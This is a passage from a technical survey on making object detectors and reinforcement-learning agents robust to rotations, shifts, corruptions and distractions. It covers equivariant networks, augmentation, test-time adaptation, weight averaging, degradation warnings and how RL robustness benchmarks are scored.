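Shifting the image lowered scores by at most 2 points, less than any of the other 11 changes in the benchmark, including noise, haze and cloud. This is compatible with the much larger gaps that Manfredi and Wang found, because shifts that raise the score and shifts that lower it cancel out when averaged over a dataset. A search for worst-case shifts might still find large gaps in these detectors.

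Rotation lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. The most severe setting, 90°, may not be the hardest, because it only rearranges the pixels of a square image, while a 45° rotation also requires interpolation and leaves empty corners. The published averages don't separate the two angles.

Shrinking the image lowered scores by 11 to 17 points and was the most damaging of the 12 changes for seven of the eight detectors. ScaleMAE lost the most, although its pretraining was designed to take scale into account. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because shrinking an image removes detail, as pixelation does.

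### Building rotation into the network

Ordinary convolution follows shifts because it applies the same filter at every position. Cohen and Welling extended this idea to rotation in 2016 with group convolution, which also applies the same filter at several angles. With weights W and N equally spaced angles, the first layer computes

y(g) = x ⋆ R_g(W), for g = 0, 1, …, N − 1

where R_g turns the filter by g × 360°/N. With N = 4, each filter produces four feature maps, one per quarter turn. Suppose a ship gives its strongest response in map 0. If the image turns by 90°, the same response appears in map 1, at the ship's new location. The later layers share their weights in a matching pattern, so a quarter turn of the image always rotates the maps and moves each of them one place along.

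The detector can then treat each output differently. Averaging over the four maps gives a class score that doesn't depend on their order, but the predicted angle of the box has to increase by 90°.

*ReDet* (Han, Ding and colleagues, 2021) applied this to aerial detection. Its detector estimates an object's angle, then turns the features in that region upright and reorders the maps to match. If the angle falls between two maps, it interpolates. With eight maps spaced 45° apart, a ship at 60° lies a third of the way from the 45° map to the 90° map, so the detector mixes them in the ratio 2:1. Keeping only the strongest map at each point is simpler but lowered AP50 on DOTA from 66.9 to 64.6.

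Newer detectors enforce rotation equivariance more strictly. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that downsampling can also break this property. If a layer samples rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3 of a 4 by 4 map, then after a quarter turn clockwise it samples pixels that were originally in rows 2 and 4. Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding a layer that first reduces the map to 3 by 3, so that the sampled pixels are the four corners, which stay corners after the turn.

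*S³E-Det* (2026) criticises ReDet and MessDet, the detector by Wu and colleagues, for not enforcing the correct rule for each output in the final prediction stage. When the image rotates, its own final stage keeps the class scores fixed and rotates the boxes with the image.

### What built-in rotation costs

Sharing filters across angles saves parameters but not necessarily computation. If a network keeps the same number of different filters, applying each at four angles multiplies the computation by four, and adding mirror images multiplies it by eight, as *Accelerated Rotation-Invariant Convolution for UAV Image Segmentation* (2025) notes. Han and colleagues instead kept the total number of feature maps, and so roughly the computation, the same. This left fewer different filters:

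| Backbone | Size | ImageNet accuracy | AP50 on DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 103 MB | 76.6% | 65.0 |
| 4 angles | 24 MB | 72.8% | 65.4 |
| 8 angles | 12 MB | 71.2% | 66.9 |
| 16 angles | 6 MB | 61.6% | 64.4 |

On ordinary photographs, where most objects are upright, the backbone lost accuracy with every increase in the number of angles. On aerial images, the detector's accuracy improved as the number of angles rose to eight, but beyond that it had too few different filters left.

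Random rotation of the training images is the obvious alternative. Han and colleagues compared the two approaches using smaller backbones:

| Detector | Random rotation in training | AP50 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDet | no | 62.6 | 8 hours |
| Ordinary | yes | 64.1 | 11 hours |
| ReDet, enlarged to match the ordinary detector's parameters | no | 66.7 | 13 hours |
| Ordinary, trained for twice as many rounds | yes | 67.3 | 22 hours |

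With enough training, the ordinary detector did slightly better than the equivariant one. The built-in property mainly saved training time and parameters.

Strict equivariance brings a smaller gain. The strict version of MessDet reached an AP50 of 79.1 on DOTA, compared with 78.5 for the looser version, which lacks the extra layers. The strict version needed 51% more computation per image and processed 25 images per second instead of 38. The extra layers alone don't explain the gain, because adding them to RTMDet, the ordinary detector on which MessDet is based, slightly lowered its score. Wu and colleagues also found that the looser version became more equivariant as it trained, so it learned part of what the strict version has built in. When they rotated the test images, RTMDet lost accuracy even at quarter turns, and both versions of MessDet lost less.

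The largest reported gain comes from *Fully Rotation-Equivariant Spectral-Spatial Learning for Multispectral Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose detector, FressDet, works on aerial images with more colour bands than a normal photograph. Group convolution alone raised averaged AP from 43.3 to 47.7, without data augmentation. In the complete detector, going from two angles to four raised AP from 51.8 to 54.3, but going from four to eight doubled the computation without improving AP.

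All these designs guarantee the property for at most a fixed set of angles, and rely on interpolation or learning for the angles in between. They also don't build in the property for changes of scale, which reduced the accuracy of the detectors in *REOBench* about twice as much as rotation did.

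## Which methods make detectors more robust?

Developers can design a network's layers to handle shifts and 90-degree rotations, but fog, noise and glare don't follow such simple rules. To make a detector more robust to these conditions, developers can change its training images, adjust the detector to each incoming image, or combine its weights with those of another detector. They can also accept that the detector will sometimes fail and add a warning for those cases.

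### What augmentation has to respect in detection

The survey *Image Data Augmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that augmentation policies learned for classification don't carry over directly to detection, partly because geometric changes to an image require matching changes to its bounding boxes.

Suppose a training image is 640 pixels wide and contains a car whose box runs from column 500 to column 600. Mirroring the image moves the box to columns 40 to 140. Cropping is harder because it can cut off part of the car. If the crop keeps only the first 540 columns, the box ends at column 540 and covers 40% of the car. If it keeps the first 510, only a 10-pixel strip of bumper remains. Keeping the label trains the detector to report a car wherever it finds such a strip, while deleting it trains the detector to treat part of a car as background. Developers can require a minimum share of the object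 to remain, but any cutoff will be wrong for some images. Rotation can also leave boxes that fit their objects loosely.

Boxes also let an operation change only the objects or only the background, instead of the whole image. Brightening just the background, for example, shows the detector the same car in different surroundings. But a box also contains some background in its corners, so changing only its contents can leave a visible edge along the border of the true box. A network could learn to find that edge instead of the car.

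*Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection* (2019) replaced hand-picked operations with an automatic search. Its search space had 22 operations of three kinds: colour changes, geometric changes that move the bounding boxes with the image, and operations that act only on the contents of a box.

A later method in the survey, scale-aware automatic augmentation, also combines image-level and box-level operations, to handle objects of different sizes. Zooming the whole image resizes every object together, so a zoom that enlarges a distant pedestrian from 20 to 40 pixels also enlarges a nearby lorry from 400 to 800, and the lorry may no longer fit in the frame. Both methods aim to improve detection in general, so higher accuracy on ordinary images wouldn't show that they help in fog or noise.

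### Training on repainted photographs

When Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on repainted COCO photographs in 2019, this was part of a larger test of augmentation. Repainting replaces an image's textures but leaves the objects where they were, so the original boxes still apply. The full test covered three datasets and also included training on the ordinary and repainted photographs together:

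| Training images | Cityscapes clean | Cityscapes mPC | COCO clean | COCO mPC | PASCAL clean | PASCAL mPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 80.5 | 48.6 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 14.1 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 | 80.4 | 56.2 |

Training on both original and repainted images gave the highest mean performance under corruption (mPC) on every dataset. It raised mPC by 41% on Cityscapes, 16% on PASCAL and 12% on COCO, and noticeably lowered clean accuracy only on COCO. Training on repainted images alone lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 15 points.

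The mixture probably kept its clean accuracy because it still contained every ordinary photograph. Textures such as fur, asphalt and brickwork help to identify objects in clean images, but a detector trained only on repainted images can't learn this, because their textures are random. In the mixture, texture is useful in half the images, while in the other half the detector has to rely more on shape, which often survives corruption. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. The mixture also has twice as many images as either set alone, so part of the gain could come from longer training.

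The benefit of repainted images also depends on when the detector trains on them. Michaelis and colleagues tested detectors whose backbones were pretrained on both repainted and ordinary ImageNet pictures, but whose detection training used only ordinary photographs. Compared with ordinary pretraining, this raised mPC from 45.7 to 50.6 on PASCAL, but only from 15.5 to 16.0 on COCO. Both gains are smaller than those from repainting the detection images, though the detectors in the two experiments differed slightly in design.

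These results are for one older detector and are now outdated, but the method needs no new labels and doesn't slow the finished detector down.

### Searching for hard augmentations

Random augmentation produces many images that the detector already handles well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection*, instead trained a second network, the policy network, to find alterations that the detector handles poorly. Their detector counts garlic seedlings in photographs taken by a ground vehicle, often in harsh sun and deep shadow.

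For each photograph, the policy network chooses one option from each of four lists:

- a change of light, such as brightness or contrast
- a change of texture, such as blur or noise
- local damage, such as erasing or pixelation
- the region to alter, which is either the whole image or only its overexposed, underexposed or normally exposed parts

It samples ten combinations per photograph and scores each one with the reward

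R = L − β(1 − SSIM)

Here L is the detector's loss on the altered image, and SSIM is that image's structural similarity to the original. The weight β is 10. A combination with a loss of 5 and an SSIM of 0.9 gets a reward of 4, while one with a loss of 7 and an SSIM of 0.5 gets only 2 because it alters the image more. The policy network becomes more likely to choose combinations that scored above the average of the ten. The detector trains on both the original and the altered images, and the policy network updates after every six detector updates.

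The penalty for changing the structure accounts for most of the improvement. AP50 was 90.7 without augmentation, 90.9 when the policy network received random rewards, 91.0 when it was rewarded only for increasing the loss, and 91.6 with the full reward formula. The better detections also helped find gaps where a seedling was missing, raising precision on that task from 70.2% to 75.0% with no change in recall. Training took 3.06 hours instead of 0.78, but the trained detector runs at its original speed because it doesn't need the policy network.

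The test was narrow. Lee and colleagues used 561 photographs of garlic seedlings, all taken with one camera system, and cut them into 2,234 smaller images. The main test set contains the darkest and brightest tenths of these images. On a second test set with an even mix of brightness levels, the gain was 0.6 points. The main detector was YOLOv3, from 2018, and the gain on a newer detector was only 0.4 points. The true boxes are squares of a standard size drawn around hand-marked points, so AP50 is a poor measure here of how well a detector fits boxes to objects of different sizes. The policy network chose the whole image 96.5% of the time, so the choice of region also added little variety. A gain of less than one point in this test is weak evidence that the method would help a car's detector in fog.

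### Adapting to each incoming image

Augmentation requires developers to guess which conditions a detector will face. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the detector to an image when it arrives, without using labels. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros et al., 2025) introduces a version for YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, two detectors that find objects named in text.

Without labels, the method can't measure whether a prediction is right, so it uses the detector's uncertainty instead. If a proposed box has probabilities p₁, p₂, … for the possible classes, its entropy is

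H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%. Lowering the entropy makes the detector more decided, but it can also make a wrong answer more confident. VLOD-TTA therefore gives more weight to boxes that many other boxes support. For each image, it works as follows:

1. The detector proposes boxes, about 8,400 for YOLO-World and 900 for Grounding DINO. The method keeps the 600 with the highest scores.
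2. It groups boxes that overlap strongly and have the same predicted class. A box in a group of n boxes gets the weight n^1.1.
3. It takes one training step to reduce the weighted average entropy. This step changes only small added layers called adapters and one extra vector for the text, while the original detector stays fixed.
4. The adjusted detector makes its prediction, and the method then resets the added values for the next image.

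In one of Belal and colleagues' examples, the detector correctly labels 167 overlapping boxes as a person and wrongly labels 45 as a dog. The best dog box scores slightly higher than the best person box (0.15 against 0.14). But with the weights above, each person box counts about four times as much as each dog box, and all the person boxes together count about 16 times as much as all the dog boxes. The training step therefore mainly strengthens the person prediction.

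The method also adjusts the text. For each class, a language model writes 16 phrases in advance, such as "a parked bicycle" for a bicycle. The method keeps the quarter of these phrases that best match the current image and mixes their scores with the detector's original ones.

Belal and colleagues tested the small version of YOLO-World on the corrupted PASCAL images. These are some of the AP50 scores:

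| Corruption | No adaptation | Ordinary entropy | VLOD-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 26.1 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Pixelation | 8.9 | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.9 | 20.5 | 22.9 |
| Motion blur | 26.9 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Fog | 70.4 | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Average of all 15 | 34.0 | 37.7 | 39.6 |

Reducing ordinary entropy, with every box weighted equally, provides two thirds of the average gain. The improvement is large for compression and pixelation but small for motion blur. On corrupted COCO images, Grounding DINO's average AP rose from 20.6 to 26.2. An earlier method, which runs a second copy of the detector as a teacher, reached 26.0 but took about a third longer per image.

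The main drawback is that the adapted detectors are slower. YOLO-World dropped from 89 images per second to 20. Grounding DINO needed 532 milliseconds per image instead of 211 on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and almost three times as much memory. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 6 metres in 211 milliseconds and 16 metres in 532, so the adapted detector would have to find an obstacle from further away to leave the car the same distance to stop.

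The gains are also smaller on street scenes, where many objects are small and few boxes overlap. On ordinary Cityscapes images, VLOD-TTA raised YOLO-World's AP only from 18.8 to 19.4. Reducing unweighted entropy slightly lowered YOLO-World's AP50 on BDD100K, from 22.0 to 21.7, so adapting without the weights can make a detector less accurate.

Resetting after every image keeps a bad adjustment from affecting later images. It also makes the method start from scratch on every frame, even during a week of fog. A method that kept its adjustments could learn from earlier frames, but its mistakes could build up.

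### Averaging two detectors

Developers often take a detector pretrained on a large dataset and fine-tune it, meaning they continue training it on their own images. This can make it less robust on other kinds of images. When Belal and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO-World on PASCAL photographs, its AP50 on PASCAL rose from 78.6 to 82.3, but its average AP50 on three sets of drawings and paintings fell from 39.1 to 36.1.

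*WiSE-OD* offers a remedy that needs no further training. It takes the weights θ of the pretrained and the fine-tuned detector and averages them one by one:

θ_new = (1 − λ) θ_pretrained + λ θ_fine-tuned

If a weight is 0.30 in one detector and 0.50 in the other, λ = 0.5 gives 0.40. Both detectors need the same architecture, including the same output layers, so that every weight has a counterpart. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, but these two are still similar because one started from the other's weights. The result is a single detector that runs as fast as either original.

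The tests used thermal infrared images, for which there are few large training sets. The pretrained detectors had learned from ordinary COCO photographs, and fine-tuning taught them to find people or vehicles in infrared. LLVIP contains images from surveillance cameras and FLIR images from a camera on a car. These are the AP50 scores for Faster R-CNN:

| Detector | LLVIP clean | LLVIP mPC | FLIR clean | FLIR mPC |
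|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained (λ = 0) | 71.2 | 41.0 | 65.5 | 33.7 |
| Average (λ = 0.5) | 96.1 | 75.1 | 82.2 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned (λ = 1) | 93.7 | 56.4 | 77.6 | 44.8 |

The averaged detector beats both originals on clean and corrupted images. Two other detectors, FCOS and RetinaNet, also improved. Their mPC gains over fine-tuning were 13 to 15 points on LLVIP and 3 to 6 points on FLIR. The two mPC columns aren't comparable because one uses corruption severity 5 and the other uses severity 2.

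Freezing the backbone and fine-tuning only the output layers takes less compute and brings much of the same benefit as averaging. Trained this way, Faster R-CNN reaches an mPC of 71.0 on LLVIP and scores 91.8 on clean images. Averaging improves mPC by only 4 points over this version, compared with 19 points over the fully fine-tuned detector. Much of the fully fine-tuned detector's fragility therefore seems to come from retraining the backbone.

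Averaging a pretrained detector with a fine-tuned one can also give poor results when one of them fails. On LLVIP with reduced contrast, the pretrained detector scored 47.5 and the fine-tuned one scored 0. Their equal average (λ = 0.5) scored only 10.6, while a mixture with λ = 0.2 scored 50.6. With pixelation, the pretrained detector scored 4.0, and lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.2 instead reduced the mixture's score from 85.1 to 66.3. No single value of λ is best for every corruption. Choosing λ by its score on the test corruptions would be tuning on the test data, so the fixed value of 0.5 gives the fairer result.

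The method takes almost no effort to try for anyone who already has both sets of weights. But the evidence comes from three older detectors on infrared images, which differ from the pretraining data more than usual. The gain may be smaller for a detector pretrained and fine-tuned on ordinary photographs.

### Recognising a degraded image

None of these methods makes a detector reliable in every condition, so a system also needs to detect when its images are bad. Becker and colleagues developed a degradation score in 2026 that a car or robot can use to decide when to slow down, switch to another model or hand over to a person, although the score doesn't improve the detector's boxes.

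The small network behind the score is trained on pairs of different photographs damaged by the same random sequence of operations, such as blur followed by compression. Training moves the network's vectors for the two photographs closer together and further from those of images with other damage, so the network has to respond to image quality and ignore what the photographs show. To make the task harder, training also includes enlarged crops from the centre of the damaged images, which are slightly less sharp.

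If z is a new image's vector, scaled to length 1, and μ is the reference vector for clean images, the score is

S = 1 − z · μ

S is 0 if the image's vector points in the same direction as the reference and 1 if the two are at right angles. The system raises a warning when S exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using clean images. A new camera may need a new threshold.

With YOLOv10, the score separated clean from corrupted COCO images with an AUROC of 0.89 at severity 1 and 0.97 at severity 5. The error rates at a fixed threshold are more useful for deciding whether to rely on the warning:

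| Threshold | Error | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of clean images trigger a warning | Corrupted images missed | 26% | 21% | 9% |
| 95% of corrupted images trigger a warning | False alarms on clean images | 57% | 39% | 9% |

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% is too high if the system reacts to single frames, because a camera that delivers 30 frames per second would produce 1.5 false alarms per second on average. The system would have to wait until several frames give the same result, which delays the warning. Even then, a false alarm may persist because consecutive frames are so similar. Becker and colleagues tested only separate images, so they did not measure how often this happens.

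The extra network adds only 0.67 milliseconds per image, or about 4% of the total processing time. It runs as a separate branch because a detector should ignore changes in image quality, while the monitor has to respond to them. When Becker and colleagues trained one network for both tasks, detection accuracy fell.

A simpler design provides much of the benefit. A classifier trained only to distinguish clean from damaged images, using the same features and kinds of damage, reached an AUROC of 0.85 at severity 1 and 0.90 at severity 5. The more elaborate training helps mainly at high severity.

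A warning also doesn't mean that the boxes are wrong. Across 120 combinations of damage type and severity, damage that was easier to recognise generally reduced YOLOv10's accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Some exceptions matter in practice. For one type of artificial darkening, the score was no better than guessing until the fifth severity.

### Which methods had seen the test corruptions?

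The results above are not equally strong evidence of robustness to unfamiliar conditions, because the methods differ in what they had seen before the test:

| Method | Tested on | Test corruptions in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted photographs | 15 standard corruptions | No |
| Search for hard augmentations | Real photographs, many very dark or bright | No, but artificial changes of light |
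| VLOD-TTA | 15 standard corruptions | Not beforehand, but it adapts to each corrupted test image |
| Weight averaging | 14 of the standard corruptions | No |
| Degradation score | Standard corruptions | Similar kinds, made with different software |

Unlike the others, VLOD-TTA therefore measures how well a detector does when it is allowed to adjust to the damage it encounters. Its results aren't directly comparable with those of a detector that stays fixed. Pretraining may also have exposed YOLO-World to similar damage.

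The degradation score was trained and tested on some of the same corruptions, including motion blur, impulse noise, JPEG compression and pixelation. Weather effects are a better test of how it handles new corruptions, since the main version wasn't trained on them. At severity 1, the AUROC was more than 0.99 for each of the four familiar corruptions, 0.99 for fog, 0.88 for frost and 0.83 for snow. It was only 0.55 for spatter, which imitates drops on the lens. The score therefore transfers to some new corruptions but not all, and it was weaker in real bad weather than on the artificial corruptions.

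The garlic detector would need a different training setup before anyone could test it on the standard benchmark, because its policy network can choose seven of the benchmark's 15 corruptions, including motion blur, pixelation and Gaussian noise.

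## How is an agent tested under transformed observations?

Because an agent's actions decide which images it receives next, the tester has to transform each image during the episode.

### The test, step by step

1. The agent trains in one environment, and the tester then freezes its weights.
2. At each step of a test episode, the environment produces an image of its true state.
3. The transformation alters this image before the agent receives it.
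4. The agent chooses an action based on the altered image.
5. The environment applies the action to the true state and works out the reward and the next state as usual.
6. After many episodes, the tester compares the average return with the same agent's return on unaltered images.

The dynamics and rewards stay the same throughout. If the tester also made the floor more slippery, a lower return could come from poorer vision or from a harder task.

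In a simulator, the tester can also alter the scene before rendering the image. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the colours, camera position and background this way, without changing the physics. Moving a simulated camera changes the perspective, so near objects shift more than distant ones. Shifting the pixels of a finished image moves everything equally and leaves an empty strip at the edge, but this method also works on images from a real robot's camera.

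Baseline agents described as trained on unaltered images have sometimes trained on slightly displaced ones. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) apply random crops to every agent's images and call the result non-augmented. In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) do the same with small random shifts.

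### Choices that change the score

The tester can draw one transformation per episode or let it change from frame to frame. Stone and colleagues compared the two on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. For agents trained without any distractions, the choice seemed to make no difference. It mattered when they combined changes of camera, colour and background and applied them in training as well as in the test. These are scores, out of a possible 1,000, for one of the better agents (QT-Opt trained on randomly cropped images):

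| Difficulty and task | Fixed within an episode | Changing during an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, average of six tasks | 317 | 343 |
| Easy, spinning an object with a finger | 711 | 393 |
| Easy, reaching for a target | 181 | 428 |
| Medium, average of six tasks | 165 | 103 |

The averages at the easy level are close, but they conceal large differences in opposite directions on individual tasks.

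When the agent receives several stacked frames, the tester must also choose whether to transform them all in the same way or each one separately. Suppose a ball moves 2 pixels to the right per frame. If the tester shifts the whole stack by the same amount, the ball's speed stays the same. If each frame gets its own shift of up to 4 pixels either way, the ball can seem to move anywhere from 6 pixels left to 10 pixels right between frames. Hansen and Wang use the same crop for all three frames in a stack. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that stacking hardly affected performance in their games, so they give their agents single frames and the choice doesn't arise.

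Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, so Cobbe and colleagues rescale them:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the highest possible return and R_min roughly the lowest. *Impoola* (2025), which uses the same games, describes R_min as the score of an agent that acts at random. Suppose a random agent scores 5 in a game, the maximum is 10, and a transformation lowers a trained agent's return from 9 to 6. The agent keeps 67% of its raw return but only 25% of its normalised return, which falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

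Stone and colleagues measured such a floor by training "blind" agents whose camera faced away from everything relevant to the task. At the medium level with changing distractions, the ordinary agents barely beat the blind ones, so a return of around 100 there is little evidence that vision is helping the agent.

*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) instead divides each score by that of PPO, a standard training algorithm, on the same game. On new levels of 16 games, the mean of these ratios for the paper's own method is 140%, but the median is 119%. A game in which PPO does badly can inflate the mean. Cobbe and colleagues prefer the mean for their normalised return because they designed the games to be about equally difficult. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*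 (2021), which describes a competition on these games, also uses the mean normalised return.

### How many agents to train

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce agents of very different quality. Running more test episodes doesn't solve this, because it only measures one agent more precisely. Hansen and Wang trained five agents per method, Cobbe and colleagues three or four, and Raileanu and colleagues ten.

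*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) notes that small numbers of runs are still common, and reports a 95% confidence interval of

mean ± 1.96 σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and n is their number. With five runs, a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, this gives 412 to 588. But the factor 1.96 is right only for large samples. For five runs it should be 2.78, which widens the interval to 376 to 624. Even ten runs can mislead. In an example in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), several standard ways of computing a 95% interval from ten runs missed the true mean.

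*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that median scores remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs. It recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and gave much narrower confidence intervals. In a robustness test, though, the excluded low scores may come from runs that failed under the transformation, so the tester should report those too.

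### How much the actions change

Return measures the total damage but doesn't show how it came about. A diagnostic that takes less compute is to run the agent on clean images and, at every step, also compute the action it would have chosen on an altered copy. The environment receives only the action chosen on the clean image, so errors cannot build up.

Raileanu and colleagues tested agents by replacing a game's background with one from another game. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an agent's action probabilities with the original background and with the new one. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged 0.25 for PPO, 0.19 for PPO trained on augmented images and 0.16 for their own method. Their method also had the highest return on new levels, followed by PPO trained on augmented images and then PPO.

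When actions are continuous, such as the force at a joint, the tester can measure the spread of the actions around those the agent takes on clean observations, as Almuzairee and colleagues do. Echchahed and Castro describe a more local test, which perturbs one part of the image at a time to find the regions that most affect the agent's actions or value estimates.

These measures can't replace return. A large change of action, such as passing a pillar on the left instead of the right, may not reduce return, while a small one, such as braking slightly later, can cause a crash. An agent that ignores its images and acts at random gets the best possible score, zero. The comparison also covers only situations that arise when the agent sees untransformed images, and a mistake may lead it to different ones.

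### Why accuracy per frame does not predict return

Suppose altered images give an agent a 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, independently of other steps. An episode has 200 steps, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step without a harmful action. The chance that an episode contains no harmful actions is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

An agent that is right 99% of the time therefore makes at least one mistake in 87% of its episodes. How much reward it loses depends on whether it can recover:

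| Effect of a harmful action | Average return out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Costs the reward for that step | 198 |
| Costs ten steps of reward, including that one | 182 |
| Ends the episode | 86 |

Per-frame accuracy is the same in all three rows, but the agent loses 1% of its reward in the first row and more than half in the last.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an agent's mistakes can cluster, as a detector's misses do in fog. If the agent makes mistakes on 10% of steps in one episode out of ten and none in the others, the average is still 1%, but at least 90% of episodes are free of mistakes. Clustering helps if a single mistake ends the episode. It can hurt if the agent recovers easily from one wrong action but not from five in a row.

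An agent's performance on clean images does not reliably predict its performance with distractions. Stone and colleagues tested two agents trained on cropped images. Without distractions, their returns were nearly equal, at 836 for SAC and 820 for QT-Opt. With fixed distractions at the easy level, the returns were 182 for SAC and 317 for QT-Opt.

### A bound on the lost reward

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) proves a limit on how much return an agent can lose when its actions change by a given amount. It models the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary shows the agent an altered state ŝ instead of the true state s, choosing ŝ from a set B(s) of allowed alterations. The agent acts on ŝ, while the environment continues from s. This is the same loop as in the test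 above, except that the adversary always picks the most damaging alteration.

Write V(s) for the expected discounted return from state s without the adversary, and Ṽ(s) for the return with it. The theorem states that

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_ŝ D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R_max

R_max is the largest absolute reward possible in a single step, and γ is the discount factor. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of actions. If fog lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.6 and the only other action is to keep going, the distance is 0.3.

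If the alteration never changes the action probabilities, the right side is zero and the agent loses nothing. An example by Zhang and colleagues shows that the bound is extremely loose for larger changes. Their environment has three states and two actions. The best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two, which earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The adversary shows the agent the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first state when the agent is in either of the others. The agent therefore always takes the wrong action, and its return falls to 0.

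The loss is 100, which is everything the agent had. The total variation distance is 1, so the bound is simply α:

2 × [1 + 0.99 / 0.01²] × 1 = 19,802

The bound is 198 times the actual loss. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is useful only if it falls below that figure:

| γ | Highest possible return | α | Change in action probabilities must stay below |
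|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 182 | 5.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 19,802 | 0.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,998,002 | 0.05% |

The bound is loose partly because it uses the largest change in any state, even one the agent never visits. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same constant but averages the change over the states the agent visits. If the agent's actions change completely in 1% of those states and nowhere else, the limit drops from 19,802 to 198, which is still almost twice the highest possible return.

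Real tests also rarely include the worst case. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that receive physical measurements instead of images. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an ordinary PPO agent scored 3,168 with accurate measurements and 2,915 with random errors of limited size, but only 734 under the strongest attack within the same limit.

In the three-state example, a policy that always takes action 1 under the adversary earns 0 when it starts from the first state and 100 from either of the others. A policy that acts at random under the same adversary earns 50 from each of the three. Which policy counts as more robust therefore depends on the state in which test episodes start.

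### What the main benchmarks vary

| Benchmark | Changes in the test | Usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Layout, artwork, and where and when objects appear | 200 or 500 levels of each game |
| DMC-GB | Colours or video backgrounds | One fixed environment |
| Distracting Control Suite | Camera position, colours and video backgrounds | With or without the distractions |
| DMC-GB2 | Colours, video backgrounds, rotations and shifts | One fixed environment, usually with augmentation |

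Procgen, by Cobbe and colleagues, consists of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. An agent trains on a limited set of levels and then plays levels drawn from the full range. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

A low Procgen score on new levels can come from unfamiliar artwork or an unfamiliar layout, so it doesn't measure only robustness to transformed images. The background swap by Raileanu and colleagues isolates the effect of the images by keeping the layout the same. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because training setups differ. For the hard version of the games, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels and train for 200 million steps, while *Impoola* gives 1,000 levels and 100 million steps.

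The DeepMind Control generalisation benchmark (DMC-GB), by Hansen and Wang, is closer to a pure test of vision. The agent trains in one environment with fixed colours, and the benchmark then tests it in four altered versions. Two randomise the colours of the background, the floor and the agent's body, one mildly and the other strongly. The other two replace either just the sky or the entire background with natural videos.

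The two video tests differ greatly in difficulty. An agent trained on cropped images scored 606 on the walking task when a video replaced the sky, but 56 when it replaced everything behind the figure. Hansen and Wang found that such agents tend to rely on details such as shadows, which correlate with reward in training but may be missing in the test.

The Distracting Control Suite lets the tester set the strength of each distraction from 0 to 1. At a camera strength of β, the camera can move around the scene by up to 90° × β in each of two directions and tilt sideways by up to the same angle. The camera's distance ranges from 1 − 0.5β to 1 + 1.5β times the original. At β = 0.2, the angles are at most 18° and the distance ranges from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original.

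The suite can also combine distractions, which lowered scores more than their separate effects suggest. With changing distractions at the easy level, QT-Opt trained on cropped images kept 80% of its score under camera changes, 97% under colour changes and 87% under video backgrounds. If these effects were independent, it would keep about 68% under all three together, but it kept 42%. A benchmark that applies one transformation at a time, as the standard corruption tests for detectors do, would not reveal this combined effect.

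### How colour and background tests hid geometric failures

DMC-GB contains no rotations or shifts, so an agent could do well on it and still fail when the camera is tilted. Almuzairee and colleagues built DMC-GB2 to add them. Its twelve test sets are easy and hard versions of six changes: colours, videos, rotations, shifts, colours combined with videos, and rotations combined with shifts.

They trained several agents with the same mixture of photometric and geometric augmentations and tested each on 100 episodes per test set. One method, SVEA, was a well-established way of training agents to cope with visual changes. These are its average scores, next to those of DrQ, a baseline trained only with small shifts:

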